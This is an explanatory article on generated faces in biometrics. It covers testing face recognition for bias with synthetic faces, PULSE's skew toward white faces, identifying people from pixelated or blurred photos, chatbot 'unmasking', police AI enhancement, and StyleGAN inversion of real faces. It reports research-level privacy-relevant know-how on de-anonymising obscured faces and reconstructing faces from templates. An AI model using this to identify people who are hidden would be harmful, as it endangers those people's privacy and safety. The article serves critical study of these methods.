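A service can also ask for evidence that no face generator can supply. Zhang advises users to turn on a second form of authentication, such as a code sent to their phone, so that a face attack alone does not open the account. When a service enrols somebody, NIST requires it to send a notice to a verified address or phone number, with instructions for disputing the enrolment. If the address or number really belongs to the person whose identity was used, the notice gives them a chance to report the fraud, though it does not prevent it.

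US agencies are also moving away from photographs of documents. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are promoting cryptographic credentials in response to AI fraud and large thefts of identity data. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences in September 2026, according to *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026).

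The authority that issues such a credential signs its contents digitally, and a service can verify the signature without judging how a card looks. A forger who blended a new face into the portrait, as the Hong Kong gang did, would invalidate the signature. The service still has to confirm that the person using the credential is its owner, and if it does so with a selfie, the liveness and injection problems remain. If the applicant submitted a morph and the authority accepted it, the morph will also carry a valid signature.

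## Can generated faces be used to test face recognition?

To find out how often a recogniser confuses elderly West African women, a tester needs photographs of many such women, taken in the same poses and light as everyone else's. Few collections meet this requirement. Many large ones contain web photographs of people who never agreed to take part, and the owners of some, such as MS-Celeb-1M, have withdrawn them. A generator can produce any number of faces without anyone being photographed, although part of this advantage is lost if it reproduces people from its training photographs. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) used software that combines generation with conventional computer graphics, and notes that graphics avoid the privacy problem and give better control.

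Generated faces also allow controlled experiments. A tester can change one attribute of a face, leave the others alone, and see whether the software makes more errors. The result is informative only if the generator changed nothing else.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to re-examine a well-known result. An earlier study had tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so the classifiers might have been reacting to hair length.

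Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and paid people to rate their skin tone, hair length, apparent gender and other attributes. For each attribute they fitted a flat boundary through the latent space, with short hair on one side, for example, and long hair on the other. The direction *n* at right angles to the boundary changes the attribute, so they could edit a face by moving its latent code *w* a distance *d* along it:

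w′ = w + d × n

Directions for different attributes overlap. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. To prevent this, they subtracted the part of the hair direction that pointed along the gender direction. For two directions of length 1, the corrected hair direction is

v = n_hair − (n_hair · n_gender) × n_gender

The researchers made eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these faces too, because the edits did not always work as intended. The roughly 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, about $6,200 in total. The researchers then removed children's faces and unrealistic or ambiguous ones, leaving 5,335 pictures.

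They tested two gender classifiers of their own. Both did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, as the commercial ones had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect once the analysis accounted for the other attributes, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all mattered. The earlier finding about who suffered the errors still stands, but adding short-haired women of all skin tones to the training data might help more than adding dark-skinned women in general. The result applies only to these two classifiers and to skin tone by itself, not to everything that differs between populations.

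Some edits had side effects even after the correction. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, and making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings. The raters had scored beards but not earrings, so the analysis could allow only for beards.

### From single faces to pairs

A gender classifier judges one picture, and people can say which gender a face appears to have. A recogniser compares two pictures, so the tester has to know whether both show the same person, and generated faces have no real identity to check against. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) relies on human judgements of whether two generated faces show the same person.

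They started with 100 faces from EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions, and turned each into six: a man and a woman each of Black, East Asian and White appearance. They treated the resulting 600 faces as 600 different people, so it did not matter if changing the race also changed the identity. They then made 16 more pictures of each person, varying pose, lighting, age or expression. These edits had to preserve identity. EG3D set the pose directly and a separate program changed the lighting, but they changed age and expression by moving through the latent space.

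Liang and colleagues formed 12,000 face pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"). The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and counted the pair as the same person if the average was at most 0.3. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give an average of 0.25, so the pair would count as the same person.

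All three open recognisers in the test made the fewest errors on White faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Pose and expression affected the recognisers more than age and lighting did. But for each group and attribute, the test had only about 1,500 pairs of different people, all derived from the same 100 starting faces. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, one or two pairs would determine the threshold, so the test is too small to compare groups at the settings a bank or border control would use.

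### When the edit changes the person

Suppose a recogniser wrongly rejects 2% of genuine pairs in every group, but an ageing edit turns 1% of White men and 5% of Black men into somebody else. The recogniser correctly rejects those pictures, and the test counts each rejection as an error. If *e* is the share of pairs in which the edit lost the identity, the measured false non-match rate (FNMR) is

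measured FNMR = e + (1 − e) × true FNMR

This gives 3.0% for White men and 6.9% for Black men. The recogniser appears more than twice as bad for Black men, but the whole difference comes from the generator.

Edits of this kind alter identity. *Face Identity-Aware Disentanglement in StyleGAN* (2023) found that editing a face's age changed its identity considerably, editing gender changed it moderately, and editing the smile or hair changed it least. In Le and Carlsson's tests, the attributes most closely tied to identity included apparent sex, heavy makeup, bushy eyebrows and high cheekbones. According to *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022), some attributes change together because of biology, such as race and skin colour, and others because of biases in the training photographs, such as gender and smiling. More balanced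 training photographs could correct only the links caused by bias.

Newer editors still have this problem. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that current models made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men. A recogniser tested on such edits could appear biased against dark-skinned men simply because the editor had changed their faces more.

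The StyleGAN studies used recognisers to measure how much identity changed. Using the same check to test recognisers would be circular, so human labels help. In the example above, people should notice many of the faces that no longer looked like the same person, and the test would then count those pairs as different people.

People are unreliable judges of unfamiliar faces, though. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average observer's error rate at 10% to 30%, depending on the test. Combining judgements reduces errors. If nine people were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent, because the same misleading detail can fool all nine. Liang and colleagues suspected that near-identical hairstyles might have influenced their annotators, although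 they found similar trends after removing the hair.

People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with, as *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* notes. If the annotators come mostly from one population, their mistakes may be concentrated in the groups the test is meant to protect. Liang and colleagues saw no sign of this in their annotators' answers, but could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. They also note that the best recognisers now outperform expert face examiners. Annotators can therefore catch an edit that plainly changed the person, but when they disagree with a recogniser about a close case, the annotators may be wrong.

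### Comparing generated test sets with real ones

Another check is to run the same recognisers on a generated set and a real one. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, built SynMulti-PIE to imitate Multi-PIE, a real collection with labelled lighting, expressions and poses. They found StyleGAN2 codes for the real photographs and used them to work out the direction and size of each edit, so that a generated smile would be about as strong as a real one. SynMulti-PIE was one of the sets that later researchers tested for leakage.

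They compared six recognisers on 64 people from each set. The table gives the FNMR at an FMR of one in 1,000, with the real photographs first. The top two recognisers are older designs that do not use neural networks.

| Recogniser | Lighting (real / generated) | Expression (real / generated) | Pose (real / generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor graph | 42% / 43% | 46% / 46% | 66% / 67% |
| LGBPHS | 43% / 30% | 42% / 38% | 72% / 67% |
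| ArcFace | 11% / 12% | 30% / 25% | 55% / 51% |
| ArcFace, retrained | 8% / 10% | 16% / 44% | 40% / 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5% / 9% | 14% / 50% | 50% / 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7% / 8% | 15% / 45% | 26% / 44% |

Twelve of the 18 results on generated faces are within five percentage points of those on real faces, and Colbois and colleagues concluded that the generated set is a good substitute. But it is a poor substitute for testing expression, where Inception-ResNet v1 made the fewest errors on the real photographs and the most on the generated ones. A buyer relying on the generated set would have rejected the best recogniser.

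The generator probably caused this in two ways. With all four neural networks, neutral and expressive pictures of the same person were less similar for generated faces than for real ones, which suggests that the edits were too strong. The invented people also looked more alike than real people do, so the threshold has to rise to keep the FMR at one in 1,000, and more genuine pairs fall below it. Colbois and colleagues did not ask human raters whether the edits had preserved identity.

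Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, made a much larger comparison, with 24 recognisers, 12 generated sets and seven real ones. They ranked the recognisers on each set and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a recogniser's positions in the two rankings, and *n* is the number of recognisers. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1.

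Of the generated sets, MorphFace, made with a diffusion model and 3D face models, and Vec2Face, made with a GAN, agreed best with the seven real sets. Both scored 0.87 when averaged over those sets and four error measures, close to the agreement among the real sets. SynMulti-PIE scored 0.03 and ControlFace10k −0.52, although both were designed for testing and the better sets were meant for training. Pictures of different people in ControlFace10k are too similar, and worse recognisers tended to rank higher on it.

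A generated set can rank recognisers well but still give inaccurate error rates. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the FNMR differed from the real figure by an average of 12 percentage points on MorphFace and 11 on Vec2Face. Some of this difference may be noise, because each generated set had only 3,000 pairs of different people, so about three pairs determined the threshold. The 24 recognisers ranged from weak to very strong, which makes them easier to rank than a few similar commercial products.

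Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not compare results by demographic group, and the usual real test sets would be a weak standard for that comparison. *SynthFaces* (2026) used an automatic classifier on five of these sets, and it labeled 63% to 88% of the pairs as White.

### Faces the generator draws poorly

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, checked whether bias measured on generated faces also appears on real ones. Geradts used text-to-image models instead of a GAN to create 4,991 fictional people from 18 ancestry groups, and showed them in passport photographs, simulated security-camera stills and video. On the passport photographs, the performance of eight recognisers hardly differed between groups. On the stills and video, the FMR for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was two to three times the average,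 while European faces had almost no false matches. Liang and colleagues' test would have missed part of this bias because it included no South or Southeast Asian faces.

Tests on two collections of real faces broadly confirmed the direction of the bias. White faces had by far the lowest false match rate (FMR) in both, at less than a fifth of the average, but results for Asian faces differed between the two. Forensic laboratories convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Using a single conversion for everybody overstates the evidence for some groups and understates it for others. The size of the bias was much less certain than its direction. With one generator, the gap between the extreme groups was about five- to ninefold, depending on the recogniser. When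 Geradts gave the same 1,008 descriptions to another generator, the gap was only two- to threefold. The recognisers were the same, so the change came from the generators.

If a generator produces too little variety within a group, strangers in that group look alike, which raises the FMR. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Geradts used ArcFace to identify the near-duplicates, so some of this difference may reflect ArcFace's own difficulty with West African faces. But compared with real faces of the same groups, the non-white generated faces lost about twice as much variety as the white ones, which suggests that the generator also contributed.

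Generating equal numbers of faces for each group does not solve this. StyleGAN2 tends to produce White-looking faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues could partly correct for that by steering the latent codes, but they could not tell which kinds of face the generator was unable to produce. A recogniser might fail on those faces, and the test would never include them. Colbois and colleagues had a similar problem with extreme poses, which are rare in FFHQ.

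### When real photographs are still necessary

Generated faces work best for finding possible weaknesses, comparing recognisers and trying out corrections. Testers still need real photographs of a particular group, taken with a particular camera, to measure how often a system will fail at a given threshold. Generated sets also represent some ordinary changes poorly, such as ageing and motion blur. Geradts recommends checking any synthetic evaluation against at least one set of real faces and a second generator.

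Generated faces gave accurate figures in one of Geradts's tests. A conversion to likelihood ratios built on generated security-camera stills worked almost as well on real surveillance pictures of 130 people as one built on those pictures. But Geradts compared several methods before choosing this one, and needed the real pictures to know which to choose. Geradts says that the method needs confirmation on other real sets.

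The question also matters legally, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a rule to the AI Act on finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. Providers may use sensitive personal data for this only if they cannot do it effectively with other data, including synthetic data. On current evidence, a provider would have a good argument for using real faces to measure how large a bias is, but a weaker one for using them in a first search for problems.

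## Can a face generator identify someone in a blurred photo?

StyleGAN's tendency to draw White faces, which makes balanced test sets hard to build, became widely known in June 2020 through a program called PULSE. Researchers at Duke University had written it to turn a tiny, blocky picture of a face into a sharp portrait. Many people feared that it could reveal deliberately blurred faces. The notes published with the *PULSE* code say this "is impossible" because the people in its portraits do not exist. That is true of the portraits, but a blurred picture can still hold enough information to pick its subject from a list of known people.

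### Searching for a face that shrinks correctly

The usual way to enlarge a small picture is to train a network on small and large versions of the same photographs, minimizing the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the large version. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) explains why the results look blurry. Many sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which smooths away wrinkles, lashes and strands of hair.

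PULSE looks instead for one sharp StyleGAN face that would turn into the given picture if somebody shrank it. With *G* for the generator, *DS* for the shrinking step and *I* for the small picture, it searches for a latent code *z* that minimises the downscaling loss:

downscaling loss = ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ₚᵖ

The loss adds up the differences between the two small pictures' pixel values, each raised to the power *p*. The search starts at a random code and takes 100 steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This takes about five seconds on one graphics processor, and the search succeeds if the loss falls to 0.001 or less. The photograph affects the result only through the loss, because the generator never receives it.

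Without a constraint, the search could drift to codes unlike those used to train StyleGAN, which often produce distorted faces. The squares of a code's 512 random numbers average 1, so its length is nearly always close to √512, or about 22.6. Almost all codes therefore lie near the surface of a sphere with that radius. An earlier method penalised improbable codes, but that penalty pulls the search towards the centre of the sphere, where there are hardly any codes. Menon and colleagues instead keep the search on the surface.

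A single code could not produce faces that shrank correctly, so they let StyleGAN's 18 layers use different codes, as in the extended latent space W+. To stop the result from ceasing to be a face, they penalised the angles θ between the codes *v* of every pair of layers:

cross loss = Σ θ(vᵢ, vⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j

### How many faces fit?

Shrinking a colour portrait from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 16 by 16 replaces each block of 64 by 64 pixels with roughly its average for each colour. The small picture has 768 values (16 × 16 × 3), while the original has 3,145,728, or 4,096 for each value in the small one. Knowing an average still leaves 4,095 of those 4,096 values free to vary.

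Most ways of filling in those values would not look like a face, but many would. PULSE can adjust the 9,216 numbers of W+ to match 768 values, so many solutions are possible. (A single code has only 512 numbers, which may be why the simpler version failed.) Starting from different random codes, Menon and colleagues produced images of visibly different people that all shrank to the same picture. Nothing in the small picture favours one of these people over another. The generator adds eyelashes, teeth and skin texture based on what it learnt from the faces in FFHQ.

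The portraits look convincing. On a scale of 1 to 5, 40 raters gave PULSE's pictures an average of 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best rival method. But PULSE's more realistic pictures were less accurate than those made by simple interpolation, which only smooths the blocks. On a standard measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better, PULSE scored 22.0 and interpolation scored 23.4. Menon and colleagues had not aimed for pixel accuracy, and neither measure tests identity.

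### The Obama picture

A Twitter user called Chicken3gg gave PULSE a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man with blue eyes and brown hair. Most people would recognise Obama in the pixelated version, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020). Robert Ness, who teaches machine learning, ran the code on photographs of himself and the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and got similarly light-skinned results. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports the same problem with Kamala Harris and the actress Lucy Liu, and says PULSE also turned some women into men. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that PULSE often made him white too.

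The white man's portrait could match the pixelated photo of Obama when shrunk because a pixel's brightness depends on the light as well as the skin. This doesn't explain why PULSE so often produced white faces. Menon and colleagues tested several possible explanations for that.

StyleGAN might have placed people of colour away from the sphere that PULSE searches. The researchers tried spheres of other sizes, with no apparent effect. PULSE might also have failed to find a match, since the original code returned its last attempt even when it did not fit. To check this, they ran PULSE on FairFace, the collection balanced by race, using 100 pictures per group and five runs per picture. The table shows how often it found a face that matched the input when shrunk.

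| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |
| Male | 88.6% |
| Female | 91.4% |

White faces had the second-lowest success rate of the seven racial groups, so failed searches cannot be the main reason that faces turned white. With only 100 pictures per group, differences of a few points may also be due to chance. More importantly, a white face found for a Black person's picture counts as a success if the pixels fit. *Image Resolution in Black and White* misreads these rates as accuracy on race after retraining on more diverse data, but PULSE has no training of its own, and FairFace was used only for testing.

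The researchers also considered whether StyleGAN could make suitable faces that the search kept missing. If so, enough random starts should have found them, but extra starts did not help. The researchers give no figures for this test or for the one with other spheres.

The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cite a study by Salminen and others in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's pictures appeared to show White people, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. If a White face and a Black face fitted the pixels equally well, this mix alone would favour the White one about seven to one. Menon's team had missed the problem because they tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces that is almost 90% White.

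StyleGAN3, a later generator also trained on FFHQ, had much the same skew. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), Cuellar, To and Mehrotra used it to generate 50,000 faces. An automatic classifier labelled 73% of them White and 5% Black.

The Obama picture set off a public argument. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed unbalanced training data, while Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that datasets alone do not explain the harms of machine learning. More balanced data would probably have made PULSE return a dark-skinned man's face more often, but the face would still not have been Obama's.

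### What the model card claims

After the episode, Menon and colleagues added a model card, a short statement of what a model is for and where it fails. It presents the face version "purely as an art project" and lists it as "Not suitable for facial recognition/identification". PULSE's output is indeed unsuitable for identification, and a better generator would not change that, because the missing details would still come from other people.

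The card also states that PULSE demonstrates that "face recognition is not possible from low resolution or blurry images", because many different faces shrink to the same picture. This shows that nobody can reconstruct the original face with certainty, but recognition only requires the picture to fit one candidate better than the others. Similarly, someone who saw half a number plate can often tell which of ten parked cars it belonged to without knowing the rest of the plate.

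Stored at eight bits each, 768 values hold 6,144 bits, and 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Most of the 6,144 bits describe lighting, pose and background, so the comparison shows only that the image could hold enough information to identify someone. The Obama picture is a counterexample to the card, since people recognised him from the same pixels that PULSE turned into somebody else.

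### Picking a person from a list

Four years before PULSE, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) tested recognition from pixelated faces in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*. They converted 66,033 web photographs of 530 celebrities to greyscale at 224 by 224 pixels, then pixelated them by replacing each square block with its average. They trained a simple neural network to name the person in each photograph, keeping back ten photographs of each celebrity for testing. The network learned to match pixelated patterns to names without having to restore the faces.

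| Distinct blocks left in the picture | Right person first | Right person in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No pixelation | 75.49% | 86.06% |
| 112 × 112 | 71.53% | 83.74% |
| 56 × 56 | 69.91% | 82.08% |
| 28 × 28 | 65.25% | 79.13% |
| 14 × 14 | 57.56% | 72.23% |
| Random guessing | 0.19% | 0.94% |

The 14 by 14 pictures contain 196 grey values, about a quarter of the number of values in PULSE's input. The network still identified the right person more than half the time, only 18 percentage points less often than with the full photographs.

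McPherson and colleagues also put photographs of 40 people through YouTube's face-blurring tool. The researchers were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the blurred faces by eye, but their network was right 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) likewise notes that simple obscuring keeps people from recognizing a face but leaves subtle information that a network can use.

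This attacker needs a lot of help. The network had about 115 training photographs of each celebrity, and McPherson and colleagues knew exactly how the test pictures had been obscured. They also split the photographs into training and test sets at random, so pictures from the same event may have ended up in both, which would have made the test easier. Most importantly, the right person was always one of the 530 people the network could choose from, so the experiment does not show how often it would wrongly name one of them when given a picture of a stranger. The experiment is closer to the situation of a social network, or of someone trying to work out which of several known officers appears in a news photograph, than to that of police with an unknown suspect.

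### Small faces and current recognisers

A recogniser that compares embeddings does not need a hundred photographs of each candidate. Researchers often test such recognisers on TinyFace, which holds 169,403 pictures of 5,139 people, averaging 20 by 16 pixels, according to Kim and colleagues' history of the field. The faces were already small in the original crowded scenes, so they include difficult lighting and obstructions that a shrunken portrait lacks.

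*FaceLiVTv2* (2026), a family of recognisers designed for mobile devices, does surprisingly well on these low-resolution images. Its best version ranked the right person first in 49.6% of searches, and another put the right person among the top 50 in 65.0%. *FaceMoE* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on TinyFace and two other low-resolution collections, IJB-S and BRIAR. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) warns that differences in how researchers align the faces can shift results by tens of percentage points, so these figures are hard to compare.

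A recogniser that is right half the time is a serious threat to somebody who relies on blurring for safety. It is also a poor basis for an arrest, because an investigator cannot tell from the ranking whether a particular match is correct.

Cuellar and colleagues measured how face recognition errors change as picture quality falls. They searched for StyleGAN3 faces in a database of 167 others, after making the faces darker, blurrier, smaller or lower in quality in other ways. About half of the people they searched for were in the database. Missed matches rose as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the pictures got worse. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

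The missed-match rates are probably too low, because each search compared a degraded picture with its original. A police search compares different photographs, often taken years apart, and covers far more than 167 people. Some of the racial difference may come from the generator. Only 2,298 of the 44,438 usable faces were Black, and Geradts's work with other generators suggests that such faces may vary too little.

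The fall in false matches also depends on a fixed threshold. In investigation mode, which has no threshold, even a badly blurred picture produces a list of names. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, though blur did not necessarily cause them.

### Enhancing a picture before the search

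Sharpening a poor photograph with a generator before running face recognition may help an investigator identify someone, because a recogniser trained mostly on clear photographs can have trouble using the information in a poor one. However, the generator cannot add information about the person unless it learnt that person's face in training.

The evidence is mixed. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that a diffusion model raised recognition by 55.4 percentage points on artificially degraded photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), tested with a single recogniser. The researchers acknowledge that real forensic pictures usually have several faults at once. LFW consists largely of public figures, so a diffusion model may have learnt some of their faces from the web.

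In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, by contrast, a strong recogniser did far better on TinyFace when given the small pictures directly than when a trained upscaler processed them first. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) warns agencies against applying restoration to every image, and stresses that a better-looking picture does not guarantee better recognition.

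NIST's guidance for examiners, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), includes an example of how enhancement can go wrong. A search with the original security-camera picture returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After a generative tool enlarged and sharpened the picture, the right person no longer appeared among the candidates. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth. One example doesn't show how often this happens. Enhancement can also bring the right person onto the list, according to the guidance, and it can give strangers high scores.

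NIST therefore tells examiners to compare any candidate with the original picture, never with the enhanced one. This should rule out many false candidates, but it cannot recover the right person if the enhancement kept them out of the search results. To find that person, the examiner would also have to search with the original.

### Removing a mask

Chatbots have made it easy to invent the missing part of a face. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him. The picture spread widely, NPR (2026) reported, and people wrongly identified the agent as the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

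Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, tested this use on 91 US senators who had appeared in public wearing medical masks. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the hidden features, then compared each reconstruction with the senator's official portrait. The table shows how often the reconstructions failed to match the portraits at different false match rates (FMRs).

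| FMR | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

For pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person, the failure rate stayed below 0.01% at every setting. (Cooper and Farid estimated these rates and the thresholds by fitting curves to a limited number of scores, so the strictest rows are approximate.)

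Even at an FMR of one in a million, nearly half of the unmasked faces matched the right senator on ArcFace. The visible eyes and forehead provide information about identity, and Cooper and Farid note that the models may have seen many photographs of well-known people. For an unknown agent, only the eyes and forehead would help. The study does not report how often an unmasked face matches the wrong person, which is the error that harmed the publisher, or how well the masked photographs would have matched without reconstruction.

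Repeating the request shows how much of the face is guesswork. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same photograph 100 times, the resulting faces' similarity to the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. As with PULSE, each attempt gave a different face that fitted what was visible.

### Enhanced pictures in appeals and in court

Police forces have published such pictures too. In September 2025, the FBI released two blurry photographs of a person of interest in the shooting of activist Charlie Kirk, and people "cleaned up" the images with AI. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of the results as a much clearer picture. According to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, the AI image showed a distorted flag on the man's shirt and a watch that was not in any of the authentic photographs. The office added a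 warning but refused to delete the post, which people had shared more than 1,000 times.

Such a picture can mislead people even after an arrest. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reported that when the authorities released the suspect's mugshot, some social media users compared it with an altered image and doubted that the police had the right man.

A year later, a North Carolina sheriff stopped using AI to enhance photographs of suspects. His office had withdrawn an altered picture it had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in, according to Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*.

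The same month, police in Auckland posted a photo of a recovered Fender bass guitar worth NZ$4,299. A staff member had used AI because the original looked too blurry, and the tool had put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the instrument. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reports that readers noticed the mismatch at once. They could do so because the post named the guitar, whereas readers of an appeal to identify an unknown suspect have nothing to check the face against.

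In court, the method used to enhance an image matters. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* explains that traditional tools adjust brightness and contrast, or enlarge a picture by using published formulas to calculate new pixels from the captured ones. Another expert can repeat the calculation and get the same result. Criminal Legal News reports that in *Puloka*, a US criminal case, the court credited testimony that some AI tools create false detail through a process that forensic video experts cannot reproduce or review. It also describes a tool that turns a smeared number plate into readable letters. Police could use those letters to trace the car's owner and then build a case with ordinary evidence, and the defence might never learn that the first lead came from invented pixels.

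## When can a generator reproduce or edit a real person's face?

PULSE produced the faces of strangers because its tiny input pictures left most facial details undetermined. Given a clear photograph, the same kind of generator can closely reproduce a real person's face, turn their head or make them smile. What it can do depends on the information it receives about the person, which may be a photograph, a template taken from a face recognition system, or an embedding used to generate new pictures of them.

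### Fitting a code to a photograph

Inversion means finding a latent code that reproduces a given photograph. Abdal and colleagues start from the code of the average face and adjust it to minimise

perceptual difference + (1/N) × ‖G(w) − I‖²

Here *I* is the photograph, *G(w)* is the generated image and *N* is the number of pixel values. The perceptual difference compares the two images using features from VGG-16, a network that classifies everyday pictures. Neither term measures identity, so the likeness comes from copying whatever details are visible in the photograph.

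Two of their tests show how little this copying depends on what StyleGAN has learnt about faces. In the first, they erased the nose from a portrait and ran the search in W+, the extended latent space with a separate code for each layer. The result still had no nose, though the search should have filled it in if the generator's knowledge of faces had controlled the result. In the second, they shifted a face 140 pixels to the right. The remaining error was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for properly placed faces and 0.75 for cats, even though the shift did not change whose face it was. A poor fit, like a close one, is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the generator has learnt a person's face.

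### Likeness against editing

People usually invert a photograph to edit it, but the codes that reproduce a face best are often hard to edit. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* calls this the distortion-editability trade-off. Distortion is the difference between the photograph and its reproduction. Editability is how well a standard change to the code, such as a step in the direction that turns the head, produces the intended change in the picture.

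StyleGAN's training used codes from the ordinary space W, so editing directions found there work best on codes near W. A search in W+ can end up far from W, where the image may match the photograph but the same directions have weaker or stranger effects.

The study's own encoder, e4e, is a network that converts a photograph into a code in one pass. It produces a single code *w* and a small offset for each later layer:

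(w, w + Δ₁, w + Δ₂, …, w + Δ₁₇)

Training keeps the offsets small and uses a discriminator to make each layer's code resemble those in W. This makes the codes easier to edit, but the reconstructed face looks somewhat less like the original.

In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) avoid much of this compromise by changing the generator. They find the best code they can in W, hold it fixed, and adjust the generator's parameters until that code produces the photograph. An extra term in the objective limits changes to the images that other codes produce.

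The table gives their results for 1,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA-HQ. Identity similarity is a recogniser's score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Identity similarity of the reproduction | Head turn produced by the same edit | Identity similarity after a 10-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (e4e) | 0.75 | 14.6° | 0.72 |
| Search in W | 0.80 | 15.0° | 0.75 |
| Search in W+ | 0.85 | 11.2° | 0.77 |
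| Tuned generator | 0.90 | 14.9° | 0.78 |

The search in W+ gave a better likeness than the search in W, but the same edit turned the head about a quarter less. Tuning gave the best likeness, and the edit turned the head almost as far as it did with the search in W. Tuning took less than three minutes per photograph, compared with less than a second for the encoder.

For the last column, Roich and colleagues may have compared each edited picture with its unedited reproduction instead of the photograph. The encoder's pictures averaged 0.79 after single edits and only 0.75 before any editing, which would be odd if both scores referred to the photograph. The column seems to show that tuning loses most of its advantage once the head turns, but if they used the reproductions, it leaves out the likeness that each method had already lost before editing.

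Tuning also changes where the information about the person is stored. Ordinary inversion leaves the generator unchanged, so deleting the code removes what was added about the person. Tuning stores details of the photograph in the generator's parameters, where they remain after the code is deleted. Roich and colleagues tuned one generator to reproduce 12 people, so even if the published StyleGAN model depicts nobody real, a modified copy may.

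Even a perfect inversion reproduces only the photograph. A portrait taken from the front contains little information about the side of the head and none about how the person will look at 70. When an edit turns or ages the face, the generator fills in the missing details from what it has learnt from other people's faces.

### From a stored template to a face

Someone who steals a face recognition system's database gets people's templates, which contain much less information than photographs. Reconstructing a face from a template is called template inversion.

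Early methods produced small, blurry pictures. The network in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) was trained on faces made by an early GAN. Later researchers produced sharp final pictures with StyleGAN, although *CLIP-FTI* (2025) notes that the eyes, noses and mouths still tended to be too smooth.

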